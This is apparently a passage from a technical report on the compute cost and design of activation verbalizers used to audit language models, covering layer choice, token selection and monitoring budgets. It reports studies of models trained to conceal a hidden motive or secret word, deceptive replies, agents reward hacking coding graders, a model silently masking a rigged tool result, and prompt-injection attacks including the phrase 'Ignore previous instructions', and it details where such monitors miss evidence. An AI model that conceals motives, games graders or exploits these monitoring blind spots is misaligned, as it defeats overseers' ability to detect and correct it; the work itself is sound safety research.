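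An SAE on all 80 layers would add only about 15% to such a run, and an SAE on one layer would add about 0.2%. Probes would add too little to notice.

Torrielli and colleagues also call it impractical to explain every position during live monitoring, even though the verbalizers they used produce only 130 tokens on average and many transcripts under audit have only hundreds or thousands of positions.

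### Training a natural language autoencoder

Explaining an activation first requires training the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100s each. That is 576 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at the hourly price above. This stage raised the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from 0.38 to 0.71.

That figure covers one layer of one model and excludes the warm start. Training separate NLAs for 80 layers at the same rate would take about 46,000 GPU-hours. Llama-3.3-70B has more than two and a half times as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, so the example model would probably need well over that. The 10,400 passes for reading all layers are largely hypothetical, partly because an auditor would first have to train 79 more verbalizers or use the existing one on layers it wasn't trained to read.

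Training an NLA costs much less for smaller models. Kameshr trained one for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on a single H100 for a total of $25. The warm start took 2.5 hours and reinforcement learning took seven. Kameshr kept the cost down by training only a small set of added weights in each half of the NLA and by using existing descriptions from kitft for the verbalizer's warm start. The total is therefore a lower bound for a hobby-sized project and gives little indication of what a frontier developer would pay.

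Each further improvement in quality takes more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If going from 100 to 200 steps raises FVE by a certain amount, the next gain of that size takes another 200 steps and the one after that takes 400. Other developers have independently reached similar levels. For example, *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, describes a run at layer 42 that started reinforcement learning at an FVE of 0.53 and levelled off at about 0.78 after 800 steps.

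More training isn't always worth the expense. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 steps of reinforcement learning and tested them along the way. Every test score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal, but they got worse at revealing when a book had been written or which technique a model had used on a mathematics problem. Reconstruction improved throughout. A team with a limited budget could skip up to four fifths of this stage by stopping early, if the properties it cares about are among those that stop improving.

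Teams can also spread the cost of training a verbalizer over several versions of a model. Torrielli and colleagues applied the public verbalizers, without further training, to twelve fine-tuned copies of the models they were built for. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. The explanations mentioned the word at 14 to 27% of positions. At positions where the text was identical for all three words, they mentioned the copy's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time, so the explanations were not based on the text alone. The fine-tuning made only small changes to the models, and a major new training run might change the activations more.

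The number of transcripts determines whether training or explaining takes more compute. Assuming the same GPU speed as before, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript at one layer of Gemma-3-27B takes about 0.2 GPU-hours at 130 tokens per explanation. The reinforcement-learning stage of training takes as much GPU time as explaining about 3,000 such transcripts. A team auditing a few dozen transcripts therefore avoids most of the compute if it can use a public NLA. In large-scale monitoring, the explanations soon take much more compute than training.

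### Smaller verbalizers

The compute needed to explain an activation is roughly proportional to the size of the verbalizer, so a smaller verbalizer would use less. An NLA starts from copies of the target model, but other verbalizers don't have to. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents a method in which one model explains the activations of another. A small trained network, the adapter, turns the activation into a series of vectors that the explaining model can take as input. The explaining model then answers a question about the text that produced the activation.

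With a 12-billion-parameter target, replacing a verbalizer of the same size with one of 4 billion parameters cut total training time by 57%, somewhat less than the two thirds that the difference in size would suggest. The first training stage fell from 7.1 to 2.7 GPU-hours per pass through the data, and the second from 26.5 to 11.6. The two verbalizers' prediction errors on held-out examples differed by only 0.059, while errors for the method's verbalizers were typically between 1.5 and 1.9.

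Quality fell gradually in a further test on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers tried verbalizers of four sizes from the Qwen3 family and scored their answers from 0 to 1 on the word sequences they shared with reference answers.

| Verbalizer | Computation per token, relative to the 8B target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.239 |
| 4 billion | 0.5 | 0.274 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 0.283 |
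| 14 billion | 1.75 | 0.296 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.286 when explaining its own activations, nearly the same as the Qwen model of equal size. Using a different family of model therefore seems to have little effect on the score once the adapter has been trained. Increasing model size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters multiplied the computation per token by 23 and raised the score by about a quarter.

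For Llama-3.3-70B, a 4-billion-parameter verbalizer would reduce the compute for a 130-token explanation from 130 passes of the 70B model to the equivalent of about 7.4, plus a small amount for the adapter. Each target model and layer needs its own adapter. It is uncertain how well the smaller verbalizer would preserve the explanation's quality. The largest target in the study had 34 billion parameters, and the 4-billion-parameter verbalizer performed at least as well on it as on the smaller targets. However, all the texts were at most 64 tokens long, and the questions were about their content, such as a person's profession or the topic of a news item. An auditor wants to know about plans and suspicions that the text doesn't mention, and a small verbalizer might lack the concepts to describe them.

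### Shorter explanations

Halving the length of an explanation halves its cost and the time needed to write it. The open verbalizers show that explanations don't need to be 500 tokens long, as Anthropic's are. The public pair for Llama-3.3-70B reaches its FVE of 0.80 with about 130 tokens.

Shortening the explanations much further would probably lose information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model compress explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into two or three sentences, then ran the reconstructor on the shortened versions. FVE fell substantially, whereas paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French reduced it only slightly. This test may exaggerate the loss, because neither the verbalizer nor the reconstructor had been trained on short explanations. A verbalizer trained with a tight length limit might fit more information into a short explanation.

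An auditor could also stop an existing verbalizer partway through its explanation, but this would remove the description of the token under study if the finished verbalizer keeps the order of the summaries used for its warm start. Those summaries list the most important features first, except that the last one always describes the very end of the text.

Combining a smaller verbalizer with shorter explanations multiplies the savings. A 4-billion-parameter verbalizer that wrote 30 tokens per activation would use about 1.7 passes of compute per layer, close to what the logit lens uses on all layers. Explaining the activations at every layer and token would still take about 137 passes, or 137 times the computation that produced the transcript. Larger reductions have to come from writing fewer explanations, for example by averaging neighbouring activations, using a detector that needs little compute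 to decide when to run the verbalizer, or reading only selected layers and tokens.

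## Choosing which layers to read

Explaining one layer of Llama-3.3-70B instead of all 80 cuts the computation from 10,400 forward passes per token to 130, so most work with verbalizers uses a single layer. Whether one layer is enough depends on what the auditor is looking for, because different layers can contain different information about the same token.

### Why the usual choice is two thirds of the way up

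The public natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Llama-3.3-70B reads layer 53 of 80. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same relative depth for the three Claude models in their main tests, and Bazzani and Mossing used layer 24 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B.

The choice of layers is based on a rough picture of what a model does at each stage. In the first layers, an activation mostly reflects the token and the words around it. In the last layers, the model turns its results into scores for the next token, and information that doesn't affect that token may become harder to read. The middle layers tend to contain more abstract information, such as the topic of a conversation or inferences about the user.

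Karvonen and colleagues used the halfway layer for the main tests of their activation oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried a range of layers and got the best results from layer 22, at 62% of the depth. It scored 0.025 higher than layer 18, the midpoint, on a benchmark where the original training recipe scored 0.244. Better training questions raised the score more, by 0.066. Bauer and colleagues recommend a layer at about 65% of the depth but caution that the best depth may differ between models and applications.

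*Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B, which also has 36 layers. The researchers compared layers 3, 9, 15, 21, 27 and 33. Answers generally improved from the early to the middle layers and were best around the middle-to-late layers.

Both results are averages over many questions, so the layer with the best average can still be a poor place to look for one particular thing.

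### How much neighbouring layers share

The main argument for reading only one layer is that the others are partly redundant. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so anything in the stream at layer 40 is still there at layer 53 unless a layer in between cancels it.

Some evidence suggests that different layers store information in at least partly similar formats. Bauer and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between layers, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They report that it is very low at the first layer and fairly stable from one layer to the next after that. Bazzani and Mossing found that an NLA trained only on layer 24 could pick up some information from much earlier layers.

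Similar activations can still differ in ways that matter. If two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.95, about 10% of the squared length of one is perpendicular to the other (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.10). A single concept could easily fit into that 10%. Bauer and colleagues report a gain of 0.05 for an oracle that received layers 21 to 25 together, compared with 0.025 for one that received only layer 22. Even nearby layers therefore seem to add some information, though not much.

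Information from an early layer can also persist but become harder to read, because later updates make it a smaller part of the activation. Suppose a concept contributes a component of length 10 to an activation of length 50 at layer 40, at right angles to the rest. By layer 53, the component is unchanged but the activation has grown to length 100. An NLA rescales each activation to length 1, so the component shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. A reconstruction that omits it has a squared error of 0.04 at layer 40 but only 0.01 at layer 53. Mentioning the concept therefore reduces the error much less at the later layer, and the verbalizer has room for only a few snippets.

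Redundancy between layers is also one-sided, because a reading of layer 53 can include what earlier layers contributed but not what layers 54 to 80 compute later.

### Anthropic's auditing game

The clearest evidence that the layer matters comes from the exercise in which AI agents looked for a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The motive involved reward models, which score a language model's replies during training in place of human raters. The language model learns to write replies that score highly. If the reward model is biased toward a certain style, for example, the language model can raise its score by using that style without giving a better answer.

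Marks and others had created the target model for an earlier study, in two stages:

1. They trained it on text that included invented documents about a fictional research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.
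2. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases in its replies while concealing that it was doing so.

The resulting model had dozens of odd habits, all for the same reason. To win the game, an auditor had to find that reason, not just list the habits.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, partly because it had no knowledge of the published game. The auditor could question the target model any number of times. Depending on the test condition, it could also use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a search tool for the training data. Each run ended when the auditor submitted a report on the root cause and the habits it caused.

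Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report counted as a win if it established that the target treated its biases as a known, documented phenomenon. An agent could show this by naming the Oxford study or by finding internal states in which a habit was labelled as a reward-model bias. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted Claude's grading instructions until its grades matched theirs. They then used the same instructions for every run.

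According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. In a typical successful run, the agent prompted the target to show one of its habits, used the NLA to explain activations across the reply, and found an explanation that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias itself.

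The NLA's training text did not include the invented documents, but the researchers started the NLA from a copy of the target, so it inherited whatever the target had learned from those documents. This advantage is realistic, since an auditor would normally build an NLA from the model under investigation. But it means the game tested whether an NLA could bring out knowledge already in its own weights.

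The benefit also depended on what else the agent could use. When agents could search the text from the first training stage, many found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and interprets the results cautiously. Agents with an NLA but no training data still failed at least 85% of the time.

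### Where the hidden motive was readable

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the game's NLA on a layer just before the midpoint of the model, rather than the usual layer, and trained the SAE on the same one. Lindsey and others had previously found a feature for reward-model bias there.

Before the game, the researchers had tested NLA explanations on nine prompts, including general ones such as a question about the target's hidden goal. They read the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn. Mentions of reward-model bias generally increased during the NLA's training, and some explanations named the Oxford study. Mentions also spiked about halfway through training, which the researchers could not explain.

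They also trained NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way up the target model. The explanations from these NLAs often mentioned specific biases of the model but did not mention reward models. This fits earlier work by Lindsey and others, who did not find features for reward-model bias at later layers.

One possible explanation is that the model uses the general idea of reward-model bias early on to decide what to write, and the later layers mostly represent the decision. Activations in those later layers may contain "add chocolate" but little about why. The experiments don't test this directly.

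Reading the later layer produced accurate information about the target's odd habits. An auditor who had read only that layer could reasonably have concluded that the NLA was working and that the habits had no common cause.

Earlier work on the same model had also shown the researchers where to look, an advantage most auditors would lack. An auditor who followed the standard advice would have started two thirds of the way through the model. The comparison between layers covers only what the explanations mentioned, so we can't infer from it how much the agents' win rate would have fallen. The 12 to 15% figure is best read as the result for a well-chosen layer.

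Another experiment suggests that the best layer for changing a model's behaviour may also differ from the one an NLA reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about a carrot and had it write the second. The NLA explanation at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse instead, used the reconstructor to turn the edited text into an activation, and replaced the original activation with it. The replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. When they tried this on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the model consistently ended the couplet with "mouse".

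A gentler method, which added only the difference between the edited and original activations, worked about half the time on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest the plan may have more influence at another layer, although it might also be spread over several tokens or poorly reconstructed. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice.

### Early layers in Qwen3-8B

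Bazzani and Mossing found more cases in which the usual layer was not the best one. They used 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. For six of the words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), their NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early-layer activation than from one at layer 24, even though it had been trained only on layer 24.

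They also tested concepts they had put into the model themselves. For each concept, they found a direction by comparing the model's activations on contrasting passages, then added it to the residual stream at layer 12 while the model processed unrelated text. The NLA's output mentioned the concept more reliably when the NLA read layer 12 or 18 than when it read layer 24.

The second result is less informative about ordinary audits, because a concept that researchers insert at layer 12 is likely to be easiest to detect near layer 12, before later layers have added much else. The secret words are stronger evidence, because the models learned them in training and nobody chose the layer at which they would appear. Still, six words in one fairly small model show only that early layers are sometimes better.

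### Reading many layers with one explanation

An auditor who doesn't know which layer to read could explain several separately, but each additional layer takes more compute. Bazzani and Mossing avoided most of this extra compute by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. Their multilayer NLA receives one token's activations from layers 8 to 35, each in its own prompt slot, and writes a single explanation.

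Explaining 28 layers together takes little more computation than explaining one, because the verbalizer processes only 27 more input positions and writes no additional text. Explanations are limited to 150 tokens, so at full length the longer input adds about 18% to the number of passes. Explaining each layer separately would multiply the number of passes by 28.

The same share of Llama-3.3-70B's layers would be about 62. Reading them together would raise the computation for a 130-token explanation from 130 passes to about 190, compared with about 8,060 for 62 separate explanations. The public NLA can't read layers together, so someone would first have to train one that can. The auditor would also need activations from all 62 layers. Storing them for the example transcript would take 10.2 GB, compared with 164 MB for one layer, but the auditor could avoid this by replaying the transcript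 and explaining the activations as the model produces them.

The multilayer NLA was better than the standard one at revealing the six secret words and the concepts added at layer 12, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Bazzani and Mossing say the improvement on the added concepts is unsurprising, since the multilayer NLA, unlike the standard one, could read layer 12.

The verbalizer receives 28 layers, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. During the main stage of training, mentioning something from another layer therefore improves the verbalizer's reward only if it helps rebuild layer 24. If a concept is prominent at layer 12 but has little effect on layer 24, the explanation may leave it out. Bazzani and Mossing acknowledge that explanations could omit useful information from other layers for this reason.

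An obvious remedy is to make the reconstructor rebuild more layers. Researchers tried this with layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24, predicting each layer either from a different token at the end of the reconstructor's input or from the reconstructor's own activation at the same depth. Neither method showed a clear benefit on their tests. The layers may share enough information that rebuilding one is sufficient, or the tests may have contained too few cases that depended on the others.

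This makes coverage harder to measure. A standard NLA reads one of the 36 activations for each token, or 2.8%, while the multilayer version reads 28, or 78%. But both write explanations of roughly the same length. The 78% shows how much information the verbalizer received, without showing how much of it reached the explanation.

Activation oracles can take several layers too, but they use a placeholder for every activation, so an oracle that reads 50 tokens at five layers needs 250 placeholders instead of the 50 it would need at one layer. Bauer and colleagues warn that this can slow training, and they think a single well-chosen layer provides most of the benefit.

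### Testing layers before an audit

The evidence supports two thirds of the way up as a starting point, but an auditor should check it against cases where the answer is already known. The test can be fairly small:

1. **Collect known cases that resemble the target of the audit.** These could be copies of the model trained to keep a secret, or conversations with a hidden instruction. In the Haiku game, a test based on individual habits would have approved the later layer, even though its explanations did not mention the motive. An auditor who is looking for motives needs test cases with known motives.
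2. **Include matched cases without the property.** Verbalizers make false claims, so a layer is useful only if its explanations mention the property more often when it is present.
3. **Search widely with cheap methods.** Probes on all 80 layers cost almost nothing to run and can show where the information is easy to detect. This doesn't guarantee that a verbalizer will mention it.
4. **Try the verbalizer on several layers.** For Llama-3.3-70B, these might be layers 20, 30, 40, 53 and 65. Good results at an unfamiliar layer are informative, but poor ones are ambiguous, because the public NLA was trained only on layer 53.
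5. **Confirm the choice on new cases.** The best of five layers may have come first by luck, so the auditor should choose the layer with one set of cases and measure its performance on another.

With 100 known cases and 100 matched ones, explaining one activation per case at each of five layers takes 1,000 explanations. At 130 tokens each, they require 130,000 passes, about as much computation as processing 13 example transcripts. This would take about three GPU-minutes at the speed assumed earlier. Training an NLA for another layer could take hundreds of GPU-hours or more, so it makes sense only after tests that need less computation have pointed to a particular layer.

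The auditor should then report which layers they read, which went unread and how the chosen layer performed on the known cases. For the example transcript, they might report that the NLA explained layer 53 at all 10,000 positions, and that layers 1 to 52 and 54 to 80 went unread. For a multilayer NLA, they should list the layers the verbalizer received and the layer the reconstructor learned to rebuild.

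## Choosing which tokens to read

Even at a single layer, explaining every token of the example transcript takes 130 times as much computation as processing it. Much of that computation would produce explanations that only describe the nearby text. In an example from Torrielli and colleagues, a user message contained a film review followed by an attacker's instructions. At the word "and" in the review, the verbalizer for Llama-3.3-70B described a quiz or interview format and predicted that the next word might be "tears". Thirty tokens later, at the word "instructions" in the attacker's text, it described a command to discard earlier instructions. An auditor who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

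Sometimes the relevant information appears at a single token, and a selection that skips that token misses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an audit in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a rigged tool, which returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not at the tokens before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

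### Selection rules

Auditors have several ways to choose positions, which differ in what they assume about where the information is.

- Random positions require no assumption at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens per transcript when they looked for signs that a model recognised a test.
- An even grid spreads the readings over the whole transcript. Eight readings of the example transcript would be about 1,250 tokens apart.
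- The last position before an answer comes after the entire question, so attention can bring information from all of it to that one place.
- Chat-template boundaries are the marker tokens that software inserts between the end of the input and the model's reply. They also come after the whole input, and their activations exist before the model has written a word of its reply.
- A ranker gives every position a score before the verbalizer runs. The auditor then explains the positions with the highest scores.

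The rules also differ greatly in cost. These figures are for one layer of the example transcript, with 130 tokens per explanation.

| Positions explained | Explanations | Forward passes | Relative to processing the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last position before the answer | 1 | 130 | 0.013 |
| Five boundary tokens | 5 | 650 | 0.065 |
| Grid of eight | 8 | 1,040 | 0.1 |
| 50 random tokens | 50 | 6,500 | 0.65 |
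| Top 5% from a ranker | 500 | 65,000 | 6.5 |
| Every token | 10,000 | 1,300,000 | 130 |

### Eight evenly spaced positions

In July 2026, two researchers tried the even grid on transcripts of AI agents that sometimes cheated at coding tasks by satisfying the automated grader without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. They had no NLAs for the agents themselves, so they passed each transcript through a monitor model, an open model of 7 to 27 billion parameters, and explained its activations at eight evenly spaced positions. A simple classifier based on word counts then predicted from the explanations whether the agent had cheated.

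The classifier did better than the monitor's yes-or-no verdict on one of three collections of transcripts, but no better on the other two. The explanations from a cheating run and an honest run of the same task could be almost identical, because both described the format of command-line text. Choosing positions by how much attention they received from the model worked no better than the grid.

The researchers had more success adding a question to the end of the transcript than searching for an existing position to read. They asked, for example, whether the agent had cheated, and explained the activation at the token where the monitor answered yes or no. This worked better than the grid on two of the collections and about equally well on the third, with fewer positions to read.

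As with activation oracles, the auditor must already know what to ask. The method also shows what the monitor represents after someone has raised the subject, which may differ from what it represented while reading. In these experiments, a classifier that used the monitor's written reasoning still caught more of the missed cheating than one that used NLA explanations, though the explanations caught some cases that the written reasoning missed.

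### The last position before an answer

Another experiment, published in June 2026, used the last position to look for unwritten reasoning. The researchers gave about 900 competition mathematics problems to three open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, and made them answer immediately, without writing any working, so any reasoning had to happen inside the network. They then generated a text explanation of the activation just before the answer and graded it for the answer, the method and the intermediate values.

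There were good reasons to choose the last position. When the researchers blocked the last token from drawing on most of the processing at the positions between the problem and the answer, the effect was fairly small, so most of the relevant computation seemed to take place at the last position.

The explanations were still of limited use. Llama-3.3-70B solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. For the problems it solved, the explanations mentioned the model's answer in 78% of cases, but often among other numbers, and singled it out in only 44%. For the 78 problems it got wrong, they mentioned the answer in 38% of cases and singled it out in 10%. Only 16% of the explanations before correct answers resembled a chain of reasoning, and none of those before wrong answers did.

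Reading the right position does not guarantee a useful explanation. Even an explanation that contains reasoning steps may not show the model's real reasoning, because a verbalizer that recovered the problem and the answer from the activation could invent plausible steps between them. The researchers could not rule this out. The models may also have done little reasoning that a verbalizer could report.

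### A study of every position

Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations covering every position of their transcripts, which let them test selection rules against a full reading. For any rule, they could count how many of the selected explanations were on-task, meaning that the judge model classified them as about the threat under audit.

The transcripts came from four datasets:

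- OpenPromptInjection contains ordinary text, such as reviews, with an attacker's instruction added to it. The researchers knew exactly where each attack began and ended.
- Tensor Trust contains attacks written by people who were trying to hijack a model that had orders to protect an access code.
- Liars' Bench contains honest and dishonest replies written by the model under audit.
- The fourth dataset uses the models trained to hint at the secret words moon, ship and snow.

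The researchers used the four open models that had public NLAs at the time: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Liars' Bench covered only the two largest, so there were 14 combinations of model and dataset.

They compared two kinds of ranker. The first kind uses a signal, a number that the model's own computation yields at each position in one forward pass. There were thirteen:

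- Four signals describe the model's prediction of the next token. Entropy, for example, is high when the model is uncertain about what comes next.
- Four describe attention. A layer's attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel, and one signal measures how much those heads differ in where they attend.
- Five describe activations. They include the length of the activation, its distance from the one at the previous position, and the share of its squared length that lies in a few very large entries.

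The other kind uses only the structure of the chat, not its words. Its features are where a position falls in the transcript, the transcript's length, which part of the chat the position is in (such as the system message, the user message or the reply) and where it falls within that part. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these features into a probability, to the judge's labels on four fifths of the transcripts and tested it on the remaining fifth.

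### How well the rankers ordered positions

The main measure of a ranker is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the ranker scores a randomly chosen on-task position higher than a randomly chosen off-task position, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranker has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the ranker tends to put the positions in the wrong order, so reversing its ranking would help.

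The results for Llama-3.3-70B show the general pattern. The last column gives the share of explanations that are on-task when an auditor reads the eight positions the structure ranker scores highest in each transcript.

| Dataset | On-task share of all positions | AUROC, best signal | AUROC, chat structure | On-task share of structure's top eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 13% | 0.673 | 0.819 | 43% |
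| Tensor Trust | 68% | 0.695 | 0.738 | 90% |
| Liars' Bench | 2% | 0.682 | 0.943 | 22% |
| Secret words | 16% | 0.723 | 0.904 | 61% |

The best single signal came from activations in 11 of the 14 combinations and from attention in the other three. No signal scored above 0.796, and chat structure beat the best signal in 12 combinations.

Torrielli and colleagues tried 234 weighted pairs of signals. For each model and dataset, the best pair ranked positions in new transcripts better than the best single signal did. According to their figures, these pairs also had a higher AUROC than chat structure in six model-dataset combinations, including all four on Tensor Trust. The advantage of chat structure is therefore less uniform than it appears in the comparison with single signals.

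Structure did better at the top of the ranking, which matters most to an auditor. In the ten combinations where on-task positions were fairly rare, an average of 49% of its top eight positions were on-task, compared with 39% for the selected signal pairs and 19% for random choice.

An AUROC can also exaggerate a ranker's usefulness if it compares positions from different transcripts. A ranker can then score well by giving high values to whole transcripts that contain many on-task positions, which doesn't help an auditor choose positions within a transcript. On Liars' Bench with Gemma-3-27B, disagreement between attention heads had an AUROC of 0.717 when all positions were pooled, but averaged 0.510 within single transcripts, barely better than chance. The researchers had named this signal in advance as their main candidate for that dataset because it had done best in a pilot.

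### Why a good signal can choose a useless token first

In seven of the ten combinations where on-task positions were rare, the position that the best signal ranked highest was not on-task in any transcript. The signals' definitions explain most of these failures.

Language models tend to produce very large values in a few fixed entries of the activation at certain tokens, mainly the first token of a text and delimiters such as punctuation. These spikes depend very little on what the text is about. The share of an activation's squared length in those few entries was one of the strongest signals for the secret words. It distinguished fairly well between ordinary positions, but it was always highest at a spike.

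Choosing tokens by how much the attention heads disagree fails in a similar way. On Liars' Bench, low disagreement indicated on-task positions. But disagreement is lowest at the first token, because every head can attend only to that token. The method therefore chose the first token before any other, although the model had not yet processed any of the conversation at that point.

This problem barely affects the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of positions, because one bad choice affects few of those pairs. But an auditor who can get only one explanation depends entirely on that choice. On Tensor Trust, the position that the best signal ranked first was on-task in only 2% of Llama-3.3-70B's transcripts, far worse than choosing at random, since 68% of all positions were on-task.

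Adding a second signal often moved the first choice away from the spike. For the secret words, the selected pair's first choice was on-task in 59% of transcripts for Qwen2.5-7B, 63% for Gemma-3-27B and 77% for Llama-3.3-70B, but only 1% for Gemma-3-12B. An auditor who uses signals should therefore check which tokens the signals select before generating explanations, and should probably exclude the opening token and any known spikes.

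### Why the same signal can point in opposite directions

Whether high or low values of a signal mark the useful positions can depend on the threat. In OpenPromptInjection, on-task positions tended to have low entropy, which Torrielli and colleagues suggest is because an injected instruction is fluent, predictable text. With the secret words, on-task positions tended to have high entropy, perhaps because the model's next-token prediction is uncertain where the withheld word would go.

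Some of the reversals are large. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of the activation in its few largest entries had an AUROC of 0.796 on the secret words and 0.261 on OpenPromptInjection. An auditor who tuned this signal on secret words and then used it to look for injected instructions would have done much worse than by choosing at random. Eight of the 13 signals ran opposite to their usual direction in at least five of the 14 combinations.

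An auditor therefore needs labelled examples of the threat to determine a signal's direction. Examples from other models sometimes suffice. Torrielli and colleagues selected signal pairs and their directions on some models and applied them to a held-out model. For OpenPromptInjection, the AUROC within transcripts was 0.778 to 0.820. For the secret words, the transferred pair did worse than a transferred single signal, and on Liars' Bench the pair averaged 0.470, slightly below chance.

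### What a 5% budget found

The researchers counted an audit of a transcript as a success if it produced at least one on-task explanation. They divided each rule's success rate by the success rate from explaining every position. A value of 0.958 means the rule succeeded in 95.8% of the transcripts in which explaining every position would have succeeded.

With a budget of 5% of positions, the results were:

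| Dataset | Random choice, at least one on-task | Chat structure, at least one on-task | Chat structure, at least three on-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.761 | 0.995 | 0.785 |
| Secret words | 0.594 | 0.958 | 0.568 |
| Tensor Trust | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

On Liars' Bench, selecting tokens by structure reached 0.813 with the threshold set at one explanation. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the lower figure to how the evidence is distributed. Whether a reply is deceptive can depend on the system prompt, on earlier turns and on whether the final answer agrees with them, so the evidence may not all be at one position.

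The stricter criterion in the last column matters because NLA explanations contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens. When they compared explanations of the last ten tokens of a text, recurring claims were more likely to be true.

Much of the fall in the last column is probably due to short transcripts. Those in OpenPromptInjection average about 140 positions, so a 5% budget allows seven explanations. If each has an even chance of being on-task, which is close to the ranker's precision, at least three will be on-task 77% of the time. The secret-word transcripts average about 70 positions, so the same budget allows only three or four explanations, and nearly all of them would have to be on-task to reach three.

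### How far the results carry over

The researchers trained the structure ranker on labelled explanations of the same threat they then used it to find. They tested it on new transcripts, but these came from the same dataset as the training examples. An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no labelled examples of it, and there is no particular reason to expect a ranker trained on prompt injection to find a hidden goal.

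The threat also appears in a predictable place in each dataset. In OpenPromptInjection, for example, the attack always follows the data it accompanies, so a ranker can do well by favouring the end of the user message. But an agent that browses the web might encounter an injected instruction in any of a hundred tool results.

Longer transcripts would make this problem worse. The dataset with the longest transcripts had a median of 264 positions, compared with 10,000 in the example. Within any one part of a chat, the ranker's score depends only on position and changes smoothly. If the example transcript contained a single reply of 8,000 tokens, the 500 highest-scoring positions in it would form one or two unbroken stretches, whatever the reply said, and the rest of the reply would go unread. Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test longer agent transcripts or more than one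 layer per model.

An explanation could also count as "on-task" without describing an attack. For OpenPromptInjection, the judge decided whether an explanation described an instruction embedded in the input. The system message states the model's legitimate task, and 28 to 47% of the explanations from that message passed. In Tensor Trust, an explanation could pass by describing a model that was obeying its orders to protect the access code. This is why on-task explanations were so common in that dataset and why choosing tokens at random had a success rate of 1.000, which is therefore very weak evidence of an ability to find attacks.

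Explanations that identified an attack outright were much rarer. For Llama-3.3-70B, 137 of about 126,000 explanations on OpenPromptInjection called the text an injected instruction or described an instruction being overridden. All 137 came from inside the attacker's text. The verbalizer described attacks most often when they contained an explicit phrase such as "Ignore previous instructions", which an auditor could find with a text search.

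On Liars' Bench, 67.5% of Llama-3.3-70B's on-task positions were in a system message, often one that told the model to lie, which anyone could learn by reading the prompt. The secret-word dataset is a better test of reading hidden states, because the word appeared in only three of the 384 transcripts. Its result of 0.958 is the most encouraging in the study, although it comes from short conversations with models trained to keep one simple secret.

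There is good evidence that the labels are informative. Within the user message of OpenPromptInjection, explanations of the attacker's text were judged on-task 13 to 66 times as often as explanations of the surrounding text. But a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made all the judgements, and nobody checked them by hand. Torrielli and colleagues list a second judge and human review as future work. An auditor who relies on such a judge can hand-grade a sample. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for their grader on 186 explanations and found 97% agreement with human judgement.

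### Spending a 5% budget on the example transcript

Decoding 5% of the tokens in the example transcript requires 500 explanations, which cover 0.06% of the whole grid. At 130 tokens each, they take 65,000 forward passes, or 6.5 times the computation needed to process the transcript. Explanations of 500 tokens would raise the multiple to 25. For one transcript, the shorter explanations take only about a minute and a half on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. For the service with a million such transcripts a day, they would occupy about 1,050 H100s, compared with 160 for generating the transcripts.

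A smaller budget may be nearly as efficient, because the share of on-task explanations changed little between budgets of 1% and 10%. For the example transcript, a 1% budget is 100 explanations, which take 1.3 times as much computation as processing the transcript. However, 1% of a transcript in the study was usually one to three explanations, so the finding may not hold for the first hundred positions of a much longer ranking.

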